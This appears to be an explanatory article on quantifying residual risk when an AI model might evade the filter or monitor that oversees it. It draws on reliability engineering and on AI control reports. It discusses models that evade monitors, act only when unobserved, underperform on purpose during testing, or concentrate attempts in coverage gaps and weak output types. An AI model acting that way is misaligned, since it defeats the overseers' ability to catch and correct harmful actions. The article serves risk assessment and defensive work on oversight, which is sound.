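# Estimating residual risk when an AI model may be able to evade its filter

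## What a filter's miss rate leaves out

In AI safety, a filter is a safeguard outside an AI model that inspects the model's outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them. Developers add filters because training does not always make a model behave well. Some filters are language models instructed to look for one kind of harm, and others are small classifiers that read the internal activity of the model they guard. A filter that flags without blocking is called a monitor, and it protects people only once someone reads the flag and acts on it.

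Every filter lets some harmful outputs through, and the share it lets through, its miss rate, is the obvious starting point for estimating the remaining risk. But developers measure the miss rate on test examples, and it carries over to real use only if the model does not, or cannot, deliberately get harmful outputs past the filter. When nobody is sure of that, estimating the risk is a problem in probability as much as in machine learning, and many of the tools for it come from older fields such as nuclear and structural engineering.

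### Measuring a miss rate

The developer runs the filter on examples that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless, then counts the errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier of that name, uses the standard terms "false positive" for a safe item that the filter flags and "false negative" for an unsafe item that it misses. The miss rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of harmful examples, so a filter that passes 20 of 1,000 harmful examples has a miss rate of 2%.

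The labels that mark examples as harmful or harmless can be wrong. *GLiGuard* reports that a hand check of its classifier's errors found a notable number of false positives where the benchmark's label was debatable and the flag arguably right. Wrong labels among the harmful examples would also distort the miss rate, especially a low one. If five of those 20 missed items were really harmless, the true miss rate would be about 1.5%.

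Most filters return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set the threshold for a set of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. (These probes read the user's request, not the model's answer, but the testing works the same way.) The chosen threshold minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. A developer can usually lower the miss rate by accepting more false alarms, so the rate partly reflects that choice.

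The miss rate also depends heavily on the examples used to test the filter. With its threshold fixed, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, 3.03% of attacks inside very long prompts, 26.25% of attacks in multi-turn conversations and 42.46% of the prompts from an automated red team, a program that generates attacks meant to get through. Any miss rate given for this probe therefore applies only to the collection of examples it was measured on.

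### Residual risk and the safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the definition of risk from safety engineering, which combines the probability that a harm occurs with its severity. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. The entry separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds more, so a figure for residual risk means little without a list of the safeguards it accounts for. For a model behind a filter, residual risk is the expected harm, or the probability of some stated harm, that remains with the safeguards in place.

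Someone then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. In many industries, the document that supports this decision is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and (since about 2024) AI developers have adopted them. Feakins and colleagues think the AI version leaves out part of the original method. An aircraft engineer argues that a plane is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with testing as one part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, they complain, developers tend to start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it.

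That complaint has some force against filters, because a low miss rate is exactly this kind of evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two sorts of safety case against people who misuse a model. One is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. The other is for models that have the capability, and it rests on attempts to break the safeguards. A filter usually becomes important when the inability argument no longer holds and the model could cause the harm if nothing stopped it. But people then tend to rely on a second inability claim, often without stating it, that the model could not get past the filter.

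### The simple estimate

Take an invented case. A company lets an AI model work on its computer systems, and a filter inspects the model's actions. The harm in question is serious sabotage. The company's assessors put the probability that the model attempts it at 1% a year. In tests the filter missed 2% of harmful actions. If an attempt does get past the filter, they think it causes the harm half the time. All three numbers are illustrative. The estimate is their product:

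probability of harm = probability of an attempt × miss rate × probability of harm given a miss

= 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000 a year. Multiplying this probability by the size of the loss gives the expected harm. If the sabotage would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

The arithmetic assumes at most one attempt a year and no damage from attempts the filter catches. The second assumption overstates the protection a monitor gives. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, illustrates the problem. The monitor it describes passes flagged items to a second stage, which discards most of them before any person looks. When staff added five transcripts from a red-team exercise to a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. The miss rate used in the multiplication should therefore cover the whole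 chain, including human review.

Still, the structure is sound, and Anthropic uses a qualitative version of it, assessing separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The problem is the middle number, the filter's 2% miss rate. Without any filter, the invented company's risk would be 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200 a year. The calculation therefore relies entirely on the 2% to conclude that the filter makes the system fifty times safer.

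### The hidden premise

Calculating the product requires the probability that the filter misses a real attempt by *this model*, but the company measured the probability that it misses an example from the test set. The two are equal only if real attempts resemble the test examples in the features that affect whether the filter catches them.

Someone may have gathered or written the harmful test examples without considering the filter, which caught 98% of them. Or the company may have told a model to get past the filter, but used an earlier, weaker model or one that lacked information the deployed model will have. In that case, the 2% miss rate reflects attempts by a model that wasn't able to evade the filter reliably.

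Anthropic's tests of its own monitor gave very different results depending on the attack. The current version flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour and 14 of 15 attacks generated by a model. It flagged about 0% when the attack used the best strategy found by a human tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic concluded that the monitor probably catches a high share of real cases, but that the share could be very low if the model knew certain strategies. Expressing that conclusion requires at least two miss rates and the probability that the model knows such strategies.

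The baseline miss rate, m0, is the share of harmful outputs the filter misses when the model is not successfully evading it. This covers models that try to evade the filter and fail, as well as models that never try. Trying can even lower the miss rate. When Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) to their short attack prompts, the selected probe missed 2.41%, compared with 8.58% for short attacks without jailbreaks.

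The evasive miss rate, m1, is the share the filter misses when a model that can evade it tries to. It may be close to 100%, but it isn't necessarily.

Evasion capability is the model's ability to deliberately get harmful outputs past the filter, and q is the assessor's probability that the model has it. In practice, a risk assessment can depend heavily on q. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the central claim of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", a broader category that includes the ability to undermine any oversight.

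Coverage, c, is the share of the model's relevant activity that the filter inspects. Even a filter with a tiny miss rate can't catch anything in the activity it doesn't inspect.

The simple estimate uses the measured 2% as m0 and implicitly sets q to zero and c to 100%. A corrected estimate weights m0 and m1 by the chance that each applies. If the model can evade the filter and the filter then misses everything, the risk returns to 1 in 200, the same as with no filter.

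q is separate from the probability that the model will try, which is the first factor in the product. A model might be quite capable of evading a filter and have no tendency to do so. The two may be connected, though. Anthropic raises the possibility of a misaligned model that must avoid getting caught and so acts only in ways that stay unnoticed (the company thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models). Such a model's attempts would cluster where the filter is weakest. Multiplying an average attempt rate by an average miss rate would then give too low an estimate, even if both averages were correct.

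### Users who attack and models that evade

Most published figures on filters concern an adversary other than the model. Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the model to do something the developer forbids. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. (They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model learned in training.) When the system makes a mistake and there is no adversary, they expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to work well. A plain miss rate is most reliable in these cases, because nothing is searching for the filter's gaps.

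The probe results above are about users, as are those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The paper compares four versions of a filter system by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that human red-teamers found per thousand queries. This is a sensible measure for a public product. With so many users, somebody will probably find a way through eventually, so the developer wants to know how much work it takes.

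When a model evades the filter on its own initiative, there is only one adversary. Every copy of it has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so if one copy can evade the filter under given conditions, the others can too. The developer can also test the model directly, which is impossible with an unknown hacker, although the model may underperform on purpose. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider.

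User attacks and evasion by the model can overlap. In the paper's example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person. A successful user attack also shows that the filter has a gap, but not that the model could find and use that gap unprompted. Both m1 and q refer to the model's own evasion, so figures from user attacks cannot simply stand in for either.

### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities m0 and q are of different kinds, which risk analysts call aleatory and epistemic, and confusing them leads to wrong answers. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the usual definitions in its guidance on uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from the randomness of events, and learning more about the system cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the system. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability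 analysis*, place aleatory uncertainty in the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty in the observer.

Whether the filter catches a particular clumsy attempt is roughly a matter of chance, because it depends on details that vary between attempts, such as the wording and the length of the transcript. Whether this model can evade this filter under given conditions, however, is a fixed fact that the assessor doesn't know. Setting q at 10% means that the assessor sees a 10% chance that the model has this ability, in which case it has it on every attempt. It does not mean that the model evades the filter on one attempt in ten.

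Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model makes 50 attempts and each has a 2% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and the probability that all 50 do is negligible. Now suppose instead that the 2% is the assessor's probability that the model can evade the filter at will, and that if it can't, the filter catches every attempt. Each attempt still has a 2% chance of getting through, but the probability that at least one does is now only 2%, and so is the probability that all 50 do.

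So the same miss rate per attempt can describe a filter that misses a small share of attempts or one that has a small chance of missing them all. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on structural reliability, warns that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who has misclassified the uncertainty may not notice. For example, if two filters each miss 2% of attempts independently, both miss 0.04% of the time. But if their misses would all come from a single ability that defeats both, and the assessor puts the probability that the model has it at 2%, adding the second filter leaves the probability of a miss at 2%.

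Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty pragmatically. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model. By that test, m0 involves both kinds, because each miss is a chance event but a larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the underlying rate. Treating evasion capability as something a model either has or lacks is also a simplification, since a model may be able to evade the filter on some tasks and not on others. But uncertainty about m0 and uncertainty about evasion capability call for different evidence. Another ten thousand labelled examples, none of them attempts to evade the filter, would narrow the uncertainty about m0 without changing q.

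## Combining the miss rate with the chance that the model can evade

The invented company in the sabotage example doesn't know whether its model can evade the filter, so it doesn't know whether the measured 2% miss rate applies. It can still calculate a single miss probability by averaging m0 and m1, each weighted by the chance that it is the right rate.

### The mixture formula

Assume for now that the filter inspects everything the model does, and that the model attempts something harmful. With probability q the model has evasion capability, and the filter misses the attempt with probability m1. With probability 1 − q it lacks the capability, and the filter misses with probability m0. Adding the two cases gives

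miss probability = (1 − q) × m0 + q × m1

Statisticians call this kind of weighted average a mixture. The company already has m0 = 2%. Suppose its assessors put q at 5% and m1 at 90%, both invented figures like the rest of the example. (Arriving at a defensible q is a hard problem of its own.) Then

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.019 + 0.045 = 0.064

The miss probability is 6.4%, more than three times the measured rate. Of those 6.4 percentage points, 4.5 come from the one-in-twenty chance that the model can evade the filter. The probability of harm becomes 0.01 × 0.064 × 0.5 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100 a year, compared with 1 in 10,000 under the simple estimate. The filter therefore reduces the probability of harm by a factor of about 16 compared with no filter, rather than 50.

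Assessors can add more cases if they think treating evasion as a yes-or-no ability is too crude. For example, they might give a 90% chance that the model can't evade the filter (2% miss rate), a 7% chance that it can on some kinds of task (30% miss rate overall) and a 3% chance that it almost always can (95% miss rate). The weighted average miss rate is then 6.75%. However, the assessors have to defend five numbers instead of three.

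### When a better filter helps

Suppose the company improves its filter and halves m0 to 1%. The miss probability falls only from 6.4% to 5.45%, and it would still be 4.5% if m0 were zero. Halving q instead would lower it to 4.2%, and halving m1 instead would lower it to 4.15%.

How much the company gains from halving m0 depends on q, as these illustrative figures show:

| q | Miss probability with m0 = 2% | With m0 = 1% | Reduction |
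|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 41% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 18.8% | 4% |

Ordinary misses and evasion contribute equally to the risk when q = m0 / (m0 + m1), which is about 2.2% here. For a weak model with q well below that, the priority is to lower m0. Above it, most of the risk comes from evasion, and more training on ordinary harmful examples does little to reduce the total. A better filter might also be harder to evade, which would lower q or m1, but a lower m0 is not evidence of this.

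Coverage, c, comes in at the next step. Everything in the uninspected share, 1 − c, gets past the filter, so

miss probability = (1 − c) + c × [(1 − q) × m0 + q × m1]

With c at 100%, this is still 6.4%. With c at 95%, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.064, or 11.1%, so the 5% gap in coverage raises the result slightly more than the possibility of evasion did. Even 11.1% may be too low, because the formula assumes that only 5% of harmful attempts fall in the uninspected 5% of activity. A model that knew where the gap was could make all its attempts there. The running example keeps c at 100%.

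### Repeated attempts

Some harms take several steps. Suppose the sabotage needs three separate actions, the filter inspects each of them, and one block is enough to stop it. If the filter misses each action with probability 6.4%, multiplying gives a probability of 0.064³, or about 0.026%, that it misses all three, but this assumes the misses are independent.

But this calculation in effect lets the model gain or lose its ability between one action and the next. The company should instead cube the two miss rates separately and only then take the weighted average:

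0.95 × 0.02³ + 0.05 × 0.90³ ≈ 0.036

The answer is 3.6%, about 140 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the case in which the model can evade.

The difference is easier to see one action at a time. The assessors start with a 5% probability that the model can evade. A miss on the first action raises that probability to 4.5/6.4, or 70%. The chance of a second miss is therefore about 64%, ten times the chance of the first. After two misses, the assessors should be 99% sure that the model can evade, and the chance of a third miss is 89%.

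The mistaken calculation is still far too low when the sabotage takes more steps. For ten steps, it gives odds of about one in a trillion, while the mixture gives 1.7%. Even the 1.7% figure assumes that a model that can evade the filter has an independent 90% chance of success at each step. If such a model instead has a 90% chance of finding a method that works every time, the figure stays at 4.5% however many steps there are.

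Nuclear risk analysts face the same problem when a plant has several valves of one type and the failure rate for that type is uncertain. If the true rate is higher than they think, it is higher for every valve. They call this shared uncertainty the state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, covers it in guidance that complements the NRC's. Deng (2018) connects the problem with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards. For such a function, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output for the average input. Cubing a probability is convex, so averaging the cubes gives a larger number (3.6%) than cubing the average (0.026%).

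Assuming independence instead overstates the risk when one miss is enough to cause the harm, as in the earlier case of 50 attempts. With the company's figures and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 73% under independence and 37% under the mixture. Assessors therefore need to settle whether the harm takes one miss or several before they can say whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

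### Stacked filters

Adding a second filter raises much the same issue. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

Real filters fall between these extremes even when nobody is trying to evade them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several filters over 560 actions by AI agents that the filters should have blocked. Two of the filters were language models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, so when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the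 time. Pairing one of these judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their miss rates. Yang also calculates how many independent filters would have performed as well as each pair. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent filters, and the judge with the rules to about 2.

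The rules missed 53% of the actions in a collection they were not designed for. A lower miss rate also did not always make them more useful. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth on one measure, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

Using judges from different companies made little difference in Yang's tests, and there is some evidence that language models tend to share errors in general. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025),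 Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Answering exam questions is very different from filtering sabotage, but a company that adds a second, stronger judge should not assume that its blind spots differ from the first judge's.

Yang's tests involved no adversary who adapted to the filters, so they measure how far *baseline* misses overlap. Evasion is a further reason for filters to fail together. Suppose the invented company adds a second filter with the same m0 of 2% and m1 of 90%, and that baseline misses really are independent. If one ability defeats both filters, the probability that both miss an attempt is

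0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.90² ≈ 0.041

If the same ability evades both filters, adding the second reduces the miss probability from 6.4% to 4.1%. A company that multiplied the two measured miss rates would claim 0.04%, which is a hundred times too low. If evading the second filter took an unrelated ability, and the model also had a 5% chance of having it, both filters would miss only 0.41% of the time. If a model that can evade one filter has a 50% chance of being able to evade the other, the figure is about 2.2%. Most of the benefit of a second filter therefore depends on whether evading it takes a different ability, which the filter's own miss rate doesn't measure.

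### A precedent from reactor protection

Engineers dealt with backups that fail together long before AI filters existed. Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) grew out of the difficulty of judging how reliable such a pair is. One of its authors had worked on assessing the plant in the early 1990s.

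Channel A is the complex system and channel B is the simple one. A "demand" is an occasion when the reactor ought to shut down, and the pair fails on a demand only if both channels fail. The probability of that is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. Assessors seldom know the covariance, but leaving it out gives the wrong answer because some demands are harder than others. In a made-up example, a tenth of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 1% of all demands, and multiplying gives 0.01%. But both channels fail on 1% of the hard demands, which is 0.1% of all demands, ten times the product.

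Some people multiply the failure rates anyway, using deliberately pessimistic values in the hope that these make up for the dependence between failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo set out to examine this practice formally in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) reject it in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* as a comparison of unlike things, since nobody knows how much pessimism is needed to offset a given amount of dependence.

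Littlewood and Rushby replace B's failure rate with the probability that B is not perfect, where "perfect" means that B would never fail, however long it ran. Their argument first assumes that the assessor knows both pA, the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB, the probability that B is imperfect.

1. On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which makes four combinations.
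2. If A works, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, it also shuts down. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about that combination, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the probability that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on today's demand. The two events are therefore independent, and the assessor may multiply their probabilities.

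The probability of failure is at most pA × pB. The two can be multiplied because whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arises, even though a hard demand can make an imperfect B fail. Zhao and colleagues picture two urns, one holding all the demands that might arise and the other all the programs that B's developers might have written. The draw from one urn has no effect on the draw from the other.

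Few systems can plausibly claim perfection, and years of running without failure can't distinguish a perfect system from one that almost never fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. They call B "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failing on a demand is no more than some tiny number ε. For a reactor that expects two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures in its lifetime. Redefining pB as the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, they prove that

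probability of failure ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

If B is quasi-perfect, both channels fail together with probability at most ε, because B alone fails no more often than that. If B is not quasi-perfect, the worst-case argument applies as before. Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's result.

### Beliefs that move together

Both proofs assume that pA and pB are known. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked even though the events are not. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an assessor who sees A fail in testing and begins to doubt that the developers understood the requirements. If they didn't, B may be flawed too. When the two beliefs rise and fall together, multiplying the assessor's best estimates of pA and pB gives an answer that is too low.

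Their remedy is to set aside a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels, and to treat the beliefs as independent otherwise:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for A and B when there is no common cause. They think 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable C for a well-engineered system of this kind. With PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Making either channel ten times better would reduce the total by less than half, much as halving m0 did little for the company's filter.

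An assessor who can't put a figure on C can instead "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. For example, someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

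The doubt that remains about a claim can matter more than the claim itself. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that B's chance of not being quasi-perfect is below 1%. Even so, the only guaranteed bound on the pair's expected failure rate is about 5%, because the two claims could both be wrong in the same 5% of cases, and the pair might then fail on every demand. To get a useful bound, the assessor also needs worst-case limits for A and B. If A certainly fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and B's chance of not being quasi-perfect is certainly no more than 10%, the bound drops to about 5 in a million.

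### What carries over to an AI filter

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse aircraft systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex working channel and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. An AI model behind a filter looks similar, though only part of their reasoning applies to it. The model is the working channel, an attempt at sabotage is its failure, and the filter is the monitor.

The general form does. A filter that lets through 2% of ordinary attempts is nowhere near perfect, so the original product pA × pB won't do. The mixture formula, however, has the same shape as the quasi-perfect bound, with m0 in the place of ε and q in the place of pB. The worst-case assumption about an imperfect channel corresponds to setting m1 to 100%. In the running example this raises the miss probability from 6.4% to 6.9%, a small price for not having to estimate m1. (If the true m1 were 30%,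 the miss probability would be 3.4%, and the shortcut would double it.)

The allowance for common causes also applies to AI filters. In 2005 two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on the aircraft. A separate component was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that component's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and it had not registered both as failed. An AI monitor can fail in the same way if a second stage discards its flags. A filter built from the same base model as the system it guards may also share some of that system's blind spots, and testing the filter alone would not reveal how many.

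The evidence for a small pB is harder to transfer to AI filters. Engineers can claim that a reactor channel is probably perfect because it is very simple, or because they have a formal proof that it meets its specification. Most AI filters are neural networks, which are not simple and have no such proof. Whether a model can evade the filter also depends on the model, so q changes when a company switches to a stronger model, even if the filter stays the same.

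The biggest difference is in step 4 of the proof. An AI model might attempt sabotage because it can evade the filter, in which case the attempt and the evasion are not independent. In a reactor, a flaw in the backup doesn't cause the primary system to fail.

### When able models are likelier to try

The figure of 1 in 3,100 a year came from multiplying a 1% chance of an attempt by a 6.4% chance of a miss. Suppose now that the 1% is an average. If the model can evade the filter, it has a 10% chance of attempting sabotage in a given year, and if it can't, the chance is about 0.53%. (These figures are invented too, and chosen so that 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.53% still comes to 1%.) The probability of harm is

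0.5 × (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.0053 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0023

That is about 1 in 430 a year, seven times the earlier figure, even though the average attempt rate, q and both miss rates are unchanged. The case where the model can evade the filter now accounts for half the probability of an attempt, up from a twentieth. If an attempt occurs, the filter has a 46% chance of missing it.

In the extreme case, the model attempts sabotage only if it can evade the filter. If the average chance of an attempt is still 1%, a model that can evade must have a 20% chance of attempting sabotage. The risk is then about 1 in 220 a year, compared with 1 in 200 with no filter. The filter reduces the risk so little because it works well only against a model that can't evade it, and in this case such a model never attempts sabotage.

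There are at least two reasons to expect some association of this kind. As mentioned earlier, a misaligned model may act only when it expects to go unnoticed, and the general skill that helps a model evade a filter may also help it notice opportunities. But the association could run the other way. If most attempts come from confused or reckless models that don't foresee being caught, the models that try will tend to be the ones that can't evade. When a model that can evade has a 0.2% chance of making an attempt and one that can't has about a 1.04% chance, the average is again 1% and the risk falls to about 1 in 6,900.

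The company can allow for either possibility by estimating the chance of an attempt separately for each case. Writing a1 for that chance if the model can evade, a0 if it can't, and h for the probability that a missed attempt causes the harm, the estimate with full coverage is

probability of harm = h × [(1 − q) × a0 × m0 + q × a1 × m1]

If a0 and a1 are equal, this is the same as multiplying the averages. Otherwise the assessors need a figure for a1 itself, which they can't get by observing models that are unable to evade the filter.

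## Average-case and worst-case miss rates

A miss rate depends on the mix of outputs used to calculate it, as the results for Google DeepMind's probe showed. The company therefore can't simply look up m0 and m1, although the formulas so far treat them as known numbers. Developers use "miss rate" for at least three quantities, which can differ greatly for the same filter.

### Three quantities with one name

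The *average over ordinary traffic* is the share of harmful outputs that the filter misses in normal use, when the model isn't looking for gaps. Developers can use it to predict how much harm the filter will miss if the model keeps behaving as usual, and it is the natural reading of m0. Serious harm is rare in ordinary traffic, so developers usually have to estimate this average from a labelled collection that they hope resembles that traffic.

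The *average over attempts produced in testing* is the share of test attacks that the filter misses. The attacks come from a red team or from a model told to get past the filter. The average describes how the filter performs against those testers, given the time and information they had. It works well for comparing two filters on the same attacks. But if the testers add more attacks of a kind the filter handles badly, the average goes up even though the filter hasn't changed.

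The *maximum* is the miss rate for the kind of harmful output the filter misses most often, out of all the kinds the model could produce. The filter would have this miss rate if the model always chose that kind, so the maximum is an upper limit on m1. Testing can only show that the maximum is at least as high as the worst result so far. For Anthropic's monitor, the attack by METR's tester shows that the maximum is close to 100%. If the tester had found no such attack, the maximum would still be unknown.

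Even the average miss rate over ordinary traffic is easy to get wrong. To calculate it from the miss rate in each category of work, an assessor should weight each rate by that category's share of the harmful outputs. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010), which analyses programs that run alongside a separate error checker, describes the tempting mistake of weighting by how common each category is in the program's work. Suppose that 90% of a model's traffic is writing code, where the filter misses 1% of harmful outputs, and 10% is server administration, where it misses 21%. Weighting by traffic gives an average of 3%. But if half of the harmful outputs occur in server administration, the filter misses 11% of all harmful outputs. Weighting by traffic can give a result that is too high or too low, so the result can't serve as a bound.

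### One weak type in ten

Here is an invented filter for which the three quantities come apart. The harmful outputs in ordinary traffic fall into ten equally common types. The filter misses 1% of the outputs in nine of the types and 31% in the tenth. Its average miss rate over ordinary traffic is

(9 × 1% + 31%) / 10 = 4%

The average miss rate in testing depends on which attacks the testers try. If half of their attacks belong to the weak type, they measure an average of 16%. If none do, both the average and the highest rate they see for any type are 1%. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes the same criticism of standard measures of robustness. Removing the worst example from a test set would probably change the worst-case figure, and the mean also depends on how the researchers chose their examples.

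A model that can find the weak type, and keeps to it, faces a miss rate of 31%, nearly eight times the average. Many models will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the model finds the weak type with probability s and otherwise picks a type at random. Then

miss probability = (1 − s) × 4% + s × 31% = 4% + s × 27%

The miss probability is 6.7% when s is 10% and 17.5% when s is 50%. It rises linearly from the average miss rate at s = 0% to the maximum at s = 100%.

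The formula has the same form as the mixture of m0 and m1. If s represents the assessor's uncertainty about whether the model knows of the weak type at all, then s is q, with m0 at 4% and m1 at 31%. But a model with evasion capability may find the weak type on only some attempts, in which case s belongs inside m1. If such a model finds it half the time, m1 is 17.5%, and with q at 5% the overall miss probability is about 4.7%.

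Whether the company uses the average or the maximum can also decide which filter looks better. Suppose a rival filter misses 5% of every type. Its average is worse (5% against 4%), but its maximum is much better (5% against 31%). The two filters are equally good when s is 1/27, or about 3.7%. If the model is more likely than that to find the weak type, the company should choose the rival.

Real classifiers show the same reversal. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers in several ways and measured their loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers, on slightly altered test pictures. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinarily trained classifier had an average loss of 0.45 when the changes were random and 18.1 when an algorithm searched for the most damaging ones. A classifier trained on such attacks did worse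 against random changes, with a loss of 0.73, but much better against the most damaging ones, with a loss of 1.4.

### When the monitored system changes

A model can gradually shift towards the cases its filter misses without trying to find them. The best demonstration comes from self-driving cars, where engineers often pair software that learns to drive with a simpler safety monitor that can brake.

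*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls a shortcut that carmakers would like to use "illusory", because a monitor's success rate depends on the driving software it monitors. The shortcut is much like the simple estimate for the sabotage example. It multiplies the share of hazards that the monitor fails to deal with by the rate at which the driving software creates hazards. This takes much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. If that share stayed fixed, carmakers could also keep retraining the driving software without testing the monitor again.

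To see whether the problem arises in practice, they built a simulated car. Its controller was a neural network that learned to drive in a virtual city. Its monitor, which involved no machine learning, used laser measurements to track obstacles and triggered the emergency brake if a collision was coming. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds.

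Every scenario had two runs. In the first, the controller drove without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. In the second, the simulator replayed the same drive with the monitor, which could brake only during the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor had been able to brake throughout the drive, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. By comparing the two runs, the researchers could check whether the monitor would have prevented each crash.

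Their main measure was the number of crashes the monitor prevented, divided by the number the controller would have caused without it. This is a detection rate that counts a crash as detected only if the braking also worked, and one minus it corresponds to a miss rate. They call the measure "coverage", but it is different from c, the share of activity that a filter inspects.

In the lightest traffic they found:

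| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between C2 and C5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the monitor's miss rate rose from 24% to 43%, and the car as a whole became slightly more dangerous. With the monitor on, C5 did worse than C2 at all four levels of traffic. The effect was largest with twice as many other vehicles on the road, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

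Averaged over the traffic levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. The shortcut of multiplying C5's own crash rate by the miss rate measured on C2 gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

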